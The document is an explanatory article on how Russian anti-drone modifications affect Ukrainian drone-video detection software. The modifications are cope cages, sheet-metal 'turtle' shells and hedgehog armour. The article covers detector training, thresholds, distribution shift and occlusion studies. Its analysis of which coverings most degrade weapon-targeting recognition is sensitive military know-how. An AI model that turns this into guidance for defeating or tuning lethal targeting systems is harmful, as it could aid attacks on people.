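# Improvised Russian vehicle modifications and Ukrainian recognition models

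## How drone-video detectors learn what a military vehicle looks like

Ukrainian forces use software to find Russian vehicles in drone video. The software learned what those vehicles look like from hand-labelled pictures, and it works best on vehicles that resemble the pictures. Since 2021, Russian vehicles have looked less and less like them. Russian forces have fixed cages over tank turrets, built sheet-metal shells around whole tanks, sent troops forward on motorcycles and buggies, used civilian cars and, in 2026, painted trucks in stripes. The cages are meant to stop drones before they reach the hull, so any trouble they cause for the software may be a side effect.

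Armies rarely publish test results for targeting software, so it is hard to establish how much trouble these vehicle modifications cause. Much of the answer has to be inferred from how the software works.

### From labelled frames to boxes and scores

The software is an object detector. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) defines the task for drones as predicting both a class and precise box coordinates for several objects in each frame. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole picture. The developer chooses a fixed list of classes beforehand, such as tank, truck and person. A detector with no class for motorcycles cannot report a motorcycle, even in a clear picture.

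Training starts with people drawing boxes around objects in images. For *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drone pictures, annotators drew a tight box around only the visible part of each aircraft, even when something hid the rest. They then cross-checked all the annotations for missing, duplicate or wrong labels. Annotators applying rules like these to a modified vehicle must also decide whether the box includes a cage that sticks out past the hull, and whether a tank under sheet metal still gets the label "tank". If two annotators decide differently, the model learns from contradictory examples.

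Armies have found labelling footage surprisingly hard. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how a Ukrainian defence ministry team wrote formal standards so that volunteers and private firms would label footage the same way. The Pentagon had more trouble with Project Maven, which it started in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the first labellers, volunteers from the US military services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the imagery.

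VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage, has 261,908 video frames, 10,209 still images and more than 2.6 million boxes, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026). Published military studies tend to use less data. Borovyk, Barmak and Lytvynenko built a Ukrainian academic system and studied it on 5,000 images and 20 hours of video (*Detection of military targets from images using deep learning models*, 2025).

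The network learns by repeated correction. It takes in a frame and outputs boxes and classes, which at first are close to random. A formula called the loss function measures the mismatch between those outputs and the annotators' labels as a single number. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights, of which there may be millions, to make that number smaller. After many passes through the pictures, the outputs match most of the labels. Developers usually start with a model already trained on everyday photographs and continue training it on military ones, which is called fine-tuning. Much of Ukraine's visual AI is built on free software such as YOLOv8, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once" because the network processes the whole image in one pass, which suits the small computer a drone can carry.

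The network learns which visual patterns to use from its training pictures, without anyone telling it to look for a turret. Borovyk and colleagues use two kinds of detector and describe how one of them, Faster R-CNN, works. Its first layers convert the image into a map of textures, contours and other visual patterns. A second stage proposes regions that might contain an object, and a last stage gives each region a class and tightens the box around it. Training favours patterns that lower the loss on the training pictures, so if every tank in those pictures stood on sand, the network can learn to use sand as a sign of a tank. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), describes such a system as comparing camera images with examples uploaded earlier, without understanding the situation as an operator does. That is a fair simplification,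 though a trained detector keeps the weights that the examples produced, not the examples themselves.

The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is only loosely a probability, and it is least reliable for objects unlike anything in the training data. Someone has to choose a confidence threshold, and the system does not show or act on detections that score below it. At that threshold, recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported detections that are real targets.

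In a hypothetical day of footage, 100 Russian vehicles appear. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 115 objects, of which 85 are vehicles, so recall is 0.85 and precision is 85/115, or 0.74. At 0.8, it flags 65 objects, of which 60 are vehicles, so precision rises to 0.92 and recall falls to 0.60. The best threshold depends on how the detections will be used. An analyst who can dismiss a false alarm in a second may want the lower one, while someone about to fire a munition based on the result may want the higher one.

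An altered vehicle can go unreported because its confidence score falls below the display threshold. A familiar tank might score 0.9 and the same tank with a strange outline 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the screen stays empty even though the network has produced a box in roughly the right place. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 brings the tank back, but also brings up every bush that scores 0.4. A new look may therefore reduce recall or, if users lower the threshold to compensate, precision. The detector may also confidently label the tank as a truck.

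Precision and recall are therefore each of little use without the other. Ukraine's Defence Ministry stated in 2025 that Avengers, its computer-vision platform, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams, a figure that UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeated in October 2026. This is the ministry's claim about its own system's recall, and it comes without a precision figure. By contrast, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, which puts precision below 0.5. Yet the review also describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

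Borovyk and colleagues chain three models. The first separates people from military equipment, the second sorts equipment into tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and other, and the third splits "other" into trucks, rocket launchers and a remainder. They report in the abstract more than 91% on every measure at every level, but in their own tables the middle level averages 88.6% precision and 89.0% recall on test images. They also score the whole system by averaging the three levels, although a truck must be classified correctly at all three. If each recall figure counts only the objects that reached that level, the whole chain finds about 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.92, or 74%, of trucks.

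A more important limitation for vehicles with a new look is that the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, in an 80/20 split. The test therefore measures performance on new pictures of familiar vehicles, not on unfamiliar ones. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian ministry's team used a harder test, with a separate validation set that did not overlap with the training data. It showed a given tank in other colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and with an anti-drone net.

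### What a vehicle shows to a camera above it

From directly overhead, a tank is a rectangle about twice as long as it is wide, with a rounder turret on top and a thin barrel that usually projects beyond the hull. When a vehicle fills only a few dozen pixels, as it does from high up, most of the usable information is in its outline. The turret and barrel help distinguish a tank from a truck, but they are also the parts a roof-mounted cage is most likely to cover. When the sun is low, the vehicle casts a shadow that resembles its side view and can be easier to recognize than the vehicle itself. Wheels and tracks are visible only at an angle, but tracks leave marks in mud and snow that lead to the vehicle.

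At closer range, detectors can also use texture, because hatches, engine grilles and blocks of add-on armour look different from canvas or flat sheet metal. A thermal camera adds information about heat, which depends less on paint than on whether the engine has been running. The US manufacturer Skydio fits its X10D drone with a thermal camera that, according to CSIS, lets operators judge whether a vehicle was recently active or is abandoned. A network trained on images of vehicles on roads, in treelines and beside other vehicles can also learn those surroundings along with the vehicles themselves.

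A vehicle's appearance in drone video varies even when nobody has modified it. *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) points out that changes in a drone's altitude and viewing angle produce significant shifts in how objects appear. The Ukrainian ministry's team ran into this problem in 2022. It had trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and drone footage replaced the roadside footage, perspective, resolution and object size all changed at once, and the models lost much of their value.

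Variety within a class also makes it harder to learn. Borovyk and colleagues found "person" the hardest class at their first level, which they attributed to human poses that give the network no consistent pattern to learn. Factory-built tanks of one model are nearly identical, but improvised additions vary, so a class that includes modified vehicles becomes a little harder to learn for the same reason.

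### Alerts, lock-on and search

Whether any of this matters depends on what the drone or the analyst uses the software for. Three uses differ sharply in how much they rely on recognition.

Alerts on reconnaissance video depend a good deal on what the detector has learned to recognize. CSIS reports that human operators still do most of the classifying and logging on Ukraine's live-video system, while algorithms help rank the streams by activity. Feeds over apparently empty fields go to the bottom. If the detector misses a type of vehicle, the whole stream can therefore look empty, so that fewer people watch it. The ministry's team uses after-the-fact analysis only for the most difficult footage, filmed from high up or at low resolution, where a person is least likely to catch what the detector missed.

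With lock-on, the pilot rather than the software recognises the target, so the target can be a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher. The pilot of an FPV drone, a small and usually explosive craft flown through its own camera, selects an object on the screen, and the software steers the drone towards it even after jamming cuts the radio link. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking on a decent camera. The software has to match only the target's appearance a moment earlier, including any cage, so an odd-looking vehicle is no harder to follow than a standard one.

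A drone can also lose its target after locking on. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. Newer products put some recognition back in to prevent this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for FPV drones, says his software recognises a target as it passes through shadow or trees, where a lock on a patch of pixels would slip. He says it raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, though this figure is preliminary and comes from the seller. The more a tracker relies on learned outlines, the more an unfamiliar outline could affect its performance.

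Autonomous search for a class of target depends entirely on recognition. In the version an expert described to UNN, an operator guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone then finds and identifies the target alone. Since no person selects the target, the drone ignores any vehicle that matches no class or scores below the threshold, and a wrong match may send a weapon at the wrong object. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, has the recognition part of this ability. According to CSIS, it detects several types of target and locks on from about a kilometre away.

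This kind of search is still the rarest of the three uses. ISW judged in June 2025 that neither army was using such drones at scale, though it relayed reports of a Russian swarm drone that selects targets without an operator approving the strike. Ukraine's Defence Ministry treats object recognition and lock-on as separate functions and says a human makes the final decision on both target and strike, according to *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті*, a Ukrainian news report published by РБК-Україна in August 2026. If drones are given more autonomy, missing or misidentifying a vehicle will have more serious consequences.

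### Three kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem distribution shift, which means that how often particular images and correct labels occur together differs between the training data and actual use. This can happen without an adversary. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026) notes that, for thermal cameras that look for small drones, new sensors or scenery can degrade a working detector and make further training necessary.

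The joint probability can change in several ways, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

**Appearance shift** occurs when the same kind of object looks different but its correct label stays the same. For example, a tank with a cage over its turret is still a tank. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that P(x) changes but P(y|x), the right label for a given image, does not. The fix is conceptually simple, which is to collect pictures of caged tanks and label them "tank".

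In a **frequency shift**, classes that were rare or absent in training become common. Motorcycles looked much the same in 2025 as in 2021, but far more of them carried soldiers into assaults. P(y), the frequency of each class, changes while P(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Detectors tend to do worst on classes they rarely saw in training, so a weakness they already had starts to matter more often. In the extreme case, the developer's list of classes omits the vehicle type entirely, and the detector cannot give it even a low score.

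In a meaning shift, which researchers also call concept shift or a change in P(y|x), the same appearance calls for a different label than before. A civilian van that an annotator would once have marked as no target may now be carrying infantry, even though its roof looks the same. More pictures of vans do not solve this, because two identical images can have different correct labels. Choosing the right one takes other evidence, such as where the van is going or who gets out. ZIR's listed target types already include civilian automobiles and minivans. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that current systems can distinguish a tank from a human but have not solved the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian.

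Real cases combine rarity with unusual appearance. A buggy with a welded frame, for example, is rarer in the training data than a truck and also looks stranger.

The effect on recall follows from simple bookkeeping. Overall recall is the sum, over all vehicle types, of each type's share of the targets multiplied by the detector's recall on that type:

overall recall = Σ (share of type × recall on type)

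Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 85% of familiar vehicles and 30% of new ones. If new vehicles make up 10% of targets, overall recall is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.795, and a user might not notice a problem. If new vehicles make up 50% of targets, recall falls to 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.575, even though the model and its performance on each type of vehicle have not changed. Each additional ten percentage points of new vehicles lowers recall by 0.055.

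A developer's test score can stay high even as new vehicles appear in the field, because a test set drawn from last year's footage contains almost none of them and will keep producing a score near 0.85. If a bizarre vehicle makes up only one target in a thousand, a detector can miss every example with barely any change in overall recall, so a striking photograph of one is weak evidence that overall recall has dropped.

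### Project Maven in snow

Public measurements of how a military detector performs under changed conditions are rare, and the best known come from the American programme, Project Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms were closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow, according to an April 2024 Kyiv Independent news item republished by Nordot.

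Snow is a clear example of appearance shift. It whitens the background, covers a tank's upper surfaces and softens its edges, but the correct label stays the same. On these numbers, snow halved the detector's success rate. The figures resemble recall, since they measure how often tanks were correctly identified, and they come with no false-alarm rate. The item also gives no human score for snow, so the gap between soldier and machine in winter remains unknown. The comparison with people may itself be unreliable. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. That may describe an earlier stage of the programme, but it is a reason to treat the 84% with caution.

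Her 2026 account explains the drop. Algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. The failure in the Philippines suggests that the algorithms had relied partly on the scenery, although the objects had changed too. The failure to detect missing turrets is a reason not to assume that a network relies on the feature a human would look at first.

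These are historical figures for American models, not Ukrainian ones, and they predate the models' retraining. The Maven team gathered new imagery, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms on it. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover, but Manson stresses that this took time and that an army can least tolerate delay in the opening days of a war.

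## Cages and screens over tank turrets

Russian crews began fixing metal screens over tank turrets in 2021, months before the full-scale invasion. These screens, known as cope cages, are metal frames or mesh meant to stop drones and munitions before they reach the hull. They predate any recognition model that Ukraine's defence ministry trained on drone footage of the invasion. Early cages were among the milder changes to Russian vehicles because the hull underneath still looked like a tank's.

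### From field-made screens to factory roofs

*New Top Attack Protection for Russian Tanks Revealed at Army 2023* (2023), from the defence news site Defensemirror, dates the first photographs of the screens to July 2021. In November 2021, The War Zone's *Russian T-80 Tank With Improvised Anti-Drone Armor Reportedly Appears In Crimea* described crude metal structures on the turret tops of several Russian tanks. The designs varied and some parts were unpainted, which suggested that units were building the screens themselves. The War Zone thought they were mainly a defence against armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target. Azerbaijan had used both to great effect against Armenian forces in 2020, and Ukraine now had the same Turkish TB2 drones.

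Ukraine also had American Javelin missiles, which strike from above. In December 2021, Russian state television showed mesh screens on the airborne forces' T-72B3 tanks, and Janes (2022), the defence intelligence publisher, named Javelin as one likely threat. The screens were meant to make the warhead explode before it touched the turret roof. According to Defensemirror, they reportedly did little against missiles or loitering munitions and caused serious problems with the tanks' radios.

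The cages gained a second purpose as Ukrainian troops dropped grenades from quadcopters and flew FPV drones into vehicles, and Russian factories adopted the idea. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Uralvagonzavod Updates Modernization Package for T-72B3 Tanks* (2024) describes the changes at Russia's main tank plant. In autumn 2022, new T-72B3Ms had fittings for crews to attach their own roof screens. The 2023 version came with a standard cage. In summer 2024, the plant added rubber-fabric screens to protect the rear of the turret and the engine compartment.

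A cage that stops a falling grenade leaves the sides open to a drone that flies in level. The War Zone's *‘Cope Cages’ Go Mainstream At Russia’s Arms Bazaar* (2023) described designs at the Army-2023 arms show outside Moscow that dealt with this by hanging mesh around the turret and filling the gap between turret and hull. By then cages had spread to rocket launchers and old T-62 tanks, and the show included an armoured ambulance caged along its entire length. Some crews topped the cage with explosive reactive armour, blocks that detonate outwards against an incoming warhead. In January 2024, Savage (2024) reported a T-80BVM with a jammer on its roof cage, meant to cut the radio link of an approaching FPV drone.

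That spring some crews enclosed almost the whole tank in sheet metal, which The War Zone describes as the extreme evolution of the cage. Others tried to set drones off further from the hull. Euromaidan Press (2026) dates thick metal spines to 2024 and "hedgehog" armour, thousands of metal strands from unwound cable, to 2025. A patent application that circulated in November 2025 proposed flexible rods that branch like a tree. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s next drone-beating tech* (2025) calls a tank with these rods a "dandelion tank" and explains that the branches would trigger FPV drones before they reached the hull.

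Bigger cages could stop the turret from turning. A 2026 factory design has a hinge that restores the gun's rotation. Cages continued to grow, and *Russian T-72 Tanks Don “Turtle-back” Anti-drone Protection* (2026) describes layered lattice screens that cover up to 70% of the hull's projections. The builders made each of these changes to counter a weapon. None of the accounts suggests that they had recognition software in mind, so any effect on a detector is a by-product.

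### What the camera loses and gains

From directly overhead, a simple roof screen hides the turret ring, the hatches and the inner part of the barrel. A lattice appears in their place and casts a shadow on the hull in sunlight. The end of the barrel, the engine deck and the edges of the hull usually remain visible. Some cages show little lattice because corrugated sheet, reactive-armour blocks or a jammer covers part of the roof.

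A cage causes an appearance shift through partial occlusion, meaning it blocks the camera's view of part of the vehicle. A hull about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide has an area of 24.5 square metres, and a screen 3 metres square covers 9 square metres of it, or 37%. Nearly two thirds of the vehicle and the whole outline of the hull remain visible, but the screen hides most of the turret, so the detector is more likely to get the class wrong than the box.

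Viewing angle changes how much the cage hides. A roof at height *h* above the turret appears to shift sideways relative to it by *h* × tan θ, where θ is the camera's angle from the vertical. For a roof half a metre up, the shift is 18 centimetres at 20° and 87 centimetres at 60°, when the camera can see under the roof to the side of the turret unless hanging mesh blocks the view. Slanted views are also harder to interpret even without a cage. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), which presents drone images taken at camera angles of 30° and 90°, notes that an object's orientation is more ambiguously linked to its visible features in the slanted 30° images.

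The effect of a mesh screen on a detector also depends on image resolution. Suppose a mesh has bars one centimetre thick every ten centimetres in both directions. If each pixel covers one centimetre, the image shows a sharp grid that was absent from the detector's training pictures. If each pixel covers ten centimetres, the bars blur into an even layer that blocks 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the view, and the turret shows through. Corrugated sheet hides the turret at either resolution.

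Distance also weakens detection, even without a cage. Detection accuracy generally fell as altitude rose in *TDBench* (2025), which used a driving simulator to place cameras 5 to 150 metres above identical scenes. In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), a YOLOv8 detector's recall stayed at 0.95 or above in the four sharpest bands of ground resolution, then fell to 0.62 in the second-coarsest band and 0.14 in the coarsest. That study did not test vehicle detection, but the steep final drop suggests that a cage could reduce detection most when a tank is so small in the picture that the detector can barely find it uncovered.

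### Experiments with partly hidden vehicles

None of the experiments described here tested a detector on caged Russian tanks. The closest one used ground-level photographs of military vehicles camouflaged with nets and branches. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncovered vehicle, then tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types, including the Russian T-90.

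Mean average precision (mAP) fell from 86.6 on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones, out of a possible 100. mAP combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds and averages the result over the classes. It is higher when the predicted boxes fit the vehicles tightly.

The team also tried two ways to prepare the detector for camouflage without training it on pictures of real camouflaged vehicles. In one, they laid black bars over training pictures, hiding 20% to 40% of each image. In the other, they used Qwen, an image-editing model, to paint realistic camouflage onto the vehicles. In both cases, the altered pictures made up a quarter of the training data.

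| Training pictures | Uncovered | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Qwen's edits added | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Foliage and netting lowered detection scores the most. Stein and colleagues attribute this to their breaking up the vehicle's silhouette, whereas multispectral camouflage changes the surface but leaves the shape largely intact. (The multispectral figures cover only four vehicle types, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.) An early roof screen falls between the two because it hides the turret but not the outline of the hull. The black bars are crude, but they raised the netting score by eight points, so a detector can gain some resistance to occlusion before anyone has photographed the specific object that will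 cause it.

The 30-point fall should not be read as an estimate for cages. The vehicles in these photographs were mostly close and clearly visible, but similar types were hard to tell apart. A drone detector with a single "tank" class does not have to make those distinctions, which makes its task easier, but it has far fewer pixels to work with. These two differences have opposite effects, and the study does not show which is larger.

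The pattern of the covering matters as well as its extent. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the vehicle in a whole picture, rather than draw a box around it, using 18 classes that included the T-62, T-72 and T-90. The researchers hid between 0% and 100% of each picture in steps of 5%, using vertical bars, a sliding block, a grid of squares, or fine streaks and dots that imitated rain and snow. They averaged accuracy over all the steps and divided it by accuracy on the clear pictures, so a model unaffected by occlusion would score 100%.

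One model scored 81.1% with bars and 62.2% with simulated rain. When 80% of the picture was hidden, bars lowered its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and rain lowered it by 60.2. The large gaps between bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle to recognise, while fine streaks of rain damage every piece a little. By analogy, a hedgehog's thousands of wires may reduce a detector's accuracy more than a plain roof screen of the same area, though the wires cover only the vehicle and the simulated rain also covered the background.

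Van Woerden and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which processes an image by first combining small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, which relates distant patches to one another from the start. Both were right 34.8% of the time on clear pictures. In rain, the convolutional network scored 32.6% and the transformer 54.7%. YOLOv8 is convolutional, so the weaker result is probably more relevant to Ukrainian systems.

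Extra training on clear pictures can even make a model less accurate on obstructed ones. Retraining only the final layer of one model raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 84.0%, but with simulated snow over 30% of the image, the retrained model was accurate 43.1% of the time and the original 49.1%. A version with every layer retrained matched or beat the original at every level of snow. Testing only on unobstructed tanks would have shown a large improvement with either method.

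*Computer Vision for UAV-based Reconnaissance under Conditions of Modern Warfare* (Kot, 2025) reports how well a YOLO-type detector at Kyiv Polytechnic found military objects in simulated aerial images. Its mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 in daylight at low altitude, 0.59 at high altitude and 0.47 in smoke. The required box fit was looser than in the Dutch detection study. Adding artificial smoke, flashes, blur and noise to the training images raised the scores to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.59. The detector improved in all three conditions, but the gap between low-altitude daylight and smoke narrowed only from 0.21 to 0.19.

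Nets laid over a cage make recognition harder still. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that camouflage nets and similar materials can suppress heat, texture and edges together, and that vehicles filmed from drones may be extremely small in the frame. An open steel lattice suppresses these features much less. The Russian factory wraps shown in 2023, which reportedly also mask heat, are closer to the materials the paper describes, and tanks at the show had both wraps and cages.

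### Slow spread and uneven cages

About two years passed between the first photographs of caged tanks and the first factory-standard cages. This pace helps developers of recognition models, because caged tanks appear in reconnaissance footage while they are still a minority, and developers can train the next version of a model on them before they become the majority. Ukrainian firms are well placed to do this because, according to CSIS, they train small models on small datasets, some of which come from their own battlefield operations.

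Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a detector finds 85% of uncaged tanks, 60% of caged ones if it has never trained on any, and 80% of caged ones after training on a few hundred examples. If 60% of tanks acquired cages overnight, overall recall would be 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.70. If the same change took two years, and a few hundred caged tanks entered the training set during that time, recall would be 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.82.

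This works only if people label the caged tanks that the current model misses. If a developer collects only frames in which the model already detects a tank, the dataset will leave out the cages that are hardest to recognize. The early screens changed a tank's appearance less, so the old model probably still detects many of the tanks fitted with them, which helps annotators find them.

The bigger limit on recognition models is the variety of the modifications. Janes' *Russia regenerates its tank force* (2025) reports that factories have fitted uniform roof kits to the T-72B3M and T-80BVM since 2023. Uniform kits are easier for both people and models to recognise in pictures, and Conflict Intelligence Team expects the rubber-fabric screens to make tanks produced from summer 2024 onwards easy to identify. But according to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, most Russian anti-drone armour still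 comes from front-line workshops, where engineers improvise. Some have welded shipping containers onto tanks, and training a model on many pictures of the factory roof does little to help it recognise those tanks.

A recognition model also cannot identify a tank by its cage alone. Ambulances and rocket launchers have cages too, as does at least one motorcycle with a sidecar, which Kyiv Post pictured in 2024. Both armies use cages, so they do not identify a vehicle as Russian. Euromaidan Press' *Russia mastered drone-proofing its tanks* reports that Ukrainian forces have begun to copy the hedgehog design as well.

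Developers may also have less time to gather examples of the newest designs. Trench Art's *Behold The Dandelion Tank* (2026) reports that the branching rods appeared on a T-90 as little as six weeks after the patent circulated, based on a photograph of one tank in a workshop. The rods would cause problems for the software if they spread across the fleet faster than developers could collect and label pictures of them.

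## Turtle tanks, covered by sheet-metal shells

The turtle tank, which appeared in April 2024, has a sheet-metal shell over its top and sides that hides both the turret and the hull. A roof cage hides the turret but leaves most of the hull visible. Russian channels nicknamed the turtle tank the "assault garage", and it looks roughly like a garage from overhead.

### From one T-72 to the "giga turtle"

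Ukrainian drone video posted on 8 April 2024 showed the first turtle tank leading a column of armoured vehicles near Krasnohorivka, in the Donetsk region. The Armourers Bench's *Is The Tide Turning Against The Turtle Tanks?* describes it as a T-72 under a trapezoidal steel structure, with a mine plough at the front. Ukrainian drones followed it back to its base, and footage shared on 9 April appeared to show it in the wreckage left by an artillery strike.

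A second version had appeared on video by 16 April. Corrugated sheet metal enclosed the tank so completely that the turret could not turn, and a jammer sat on the roof. In the footage, the tank takes a wrong turn, probably because the driver could see so little. By 5 May, another tank had wire cages over its shell and heavy mine rollers in front. Its driver seems to have steered using a monitor made for a car's rear-view camera.

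*Ode to the Turtle Tank* (Ryan, 2024) sorts the designs into generations, with the shell first, then jammers, then added cages and mine rollers. Individual vehicles did not always follow this sequence. The first had a mine plough, and many later ones had no mine-clearing gear, according to Army Recognition's *Everything We Know About Russian Turtle Tanks in Ukraine*.

Many of these tanks lost the use of their turrets. The builders of one T-62 welded the shell's frame to the turret, which stopped the turret from turning. In May 2024 Russia's Zvezda News showed a T-72 that repair crews had turned into a troop carrier by removing its turret and adding a shell. In *Turtle Tanks Are An Evolutionary Dead End* (2026), Axe reports that the Czech analyst Jakub Janovsky thinks turtle tanks work, but not as tanks. The added armour usually slows them, partly blinds the crew and stops the turret from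 turning fully. But Janovsky estimates that they can take up to 15 FPV hits before serious damage, and that destroying one may take 50. During an assault towards Siversk in October 2025, one took around 25 mines and drones before the next drone disabled it, according to Trench Art's *One Very Tough Russian Tank Got Hit 25 Times* (2025).

The shape kept changing. Trench Art's *The Monstrosity* describes a 2025 vehicle with metal quills on top of its plating. Trench Art's *Russia's Turtle Tank Bridgelayer Is Proof The Russian Army Can Learn* (2025) describes a T-80 turtle tank that carries an assault bridge. The biggest may be the "giga turtle" of Russia's 4th Motor Rifle Brigade, which attacked towards Kostiantynivka in March 2026. It has floors for infantry under the plating, a rear extension for more troops, dangling chains, spines, mine rollers and jammers. One observer put its speed at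 10 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s enormous “giga turtle” tank covered in chains, spines, and mine rollers* (2026).

How common turtle tanks became is unclear. In about January 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Check out this super rare Russian T-64 turtle tank* called them commonplace along the whole front. That same month Ivan Kyrychevsky, a weapons expert serving in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, wrote that Russia had only a limited number, according to РБК-Україна. Both could be true if many units have one or two each. Kyrychevsky also wrote that troops build them in the field from whatever is at hand, that the extra metal wears out the chassis, and that the tanks often break down before reaching the start line.

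Turtle tanks were still around in late 2026. The giga turtles had become rarer over the winter, when Russian commanders mostly sent infantry forward on foot, and returned as the ground dried. In November, Axe reported in *Russia hasn't given up on its bridge-carrying turtle tank* (2026) that the bridgelayer might be used to cross the water obstacles south of Kramatorsk. But according to Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), armour of any kind is a small part of the Russian effort, which relies mainly on tiny groups of infantry on foot. Militarnyi's *Russia Intensifies Offensive on Donbas Fortress Belt, Losing More Equipment* (2026) describes a larger assault on 13 November with three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten light vehicles, but does not mention whether any of the tanks had a shell.

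### A roof where the tank should be

A shell 7.5 metres long and 4 metres wide covers the whole hull when seen from directly overhead, so the picture shows the shell's outline instead of the tank's. Some shells have a flat top, and others have a pitched one like a shed's. The gun still stuck out at the front of the early tanks that the South China Morning Post described, but several filmed in May 2024 had no visible gun.

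Tilting the camera helps less with a shell than with a cage, because the shell's side panels also block the angled view. The camera may still capture the tracks below the panels, or the front opening if the drone is in front of the tank.

People also have trouble identifying these vehicles. According to Army Recognition's *New Russian Turtle Tank Equipped with Jamming System Spotted in Ukraine* (2024), it was nearly impossible to tell what kind of tank was under the second shell. Infostart's *Az ukránok kilőtték az orosz teknőstankot, ez komoly siker a fronton* (2026), a Hungarian report on the strike that Kyrychevsky discussed, also describes the exact type as hard to identify because the additions distort the vehicle's shape.

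The shell sometimes makes it hard to tell whether the vehicle underneath is a tank. By May 2024 Russian troops had also put shells on BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and MT-LB light tracked carriers. When FPV drones hit a shell-covered vehicle called the "Scorpion" that month, the Ukrainian open-source group CyberBoroshno suggested that it was an unusual MT-LB, while The Armourers Bench thought it was more likely a T-62M without its gun.

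### How a detector could fail

No Ukrainian developer or soldier seems to have publicly described how recognition software handled turtle tanks. The effect on detectors therefore has to be inferred from how they work, and it could be smaller than the vehicle's appearance suggests.

One reason to expect a detector to miss turtle tanks is that, during training, the loss function penalises it for reporting an object where annotators drew no box. Drone footage of Ukrainian villages is likely to contain many sheds, garages and barns, so the detector may have learned to ignore roofs like a turtle tank's.

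A detector can label a turtle tank as a building only if "building" is on its class list. *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) lists the ZIR kit's classes as infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. If a system with these classes cannot distinguish a turtle tank from a shed, it produces no detection.

A detector might also recognise a vehicle but split its score between classes. The shell resembles the cargo body of a truck, so the detector could score the same box 0.35 for "tank" and 0.40 for "truck". With a threshold of 0.5, it would display neither. If the classes are mutually exclusive and the scores are read as probabilities, there is a 75% chance that the object is a tank or a truck.

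A turtle tank reported as a truck would still count as found if both belonged to one broader class. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses, military trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class to test models trained on civilian pictures. The broader class helps an analyst who wants to know where to look, but a drone assigned to attack only tanks must distinguish them from other vehicles.

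Camouflage mainly made vehicles harder to identify in the ground-level photographs that Stein and colleagues used. In images taken from high above, a shell could also make a vehicle harder to detect.

Several cues still distinguish a turtle tank from a shed, and the most obvious is movement. At 10 km/h, a giga turtle covers 2.8 metres a second. If each pixel spans 10 centimetres, the vehicle moves about one pixel between frames at 25 frames a second, but 28 pixels over a full second, which software can easily measure in video from a steady drone. A detector that processes each frame separately cannot use this cue, so the system needs a second program that compares frames. Movement cannot identify a parked vehicle.

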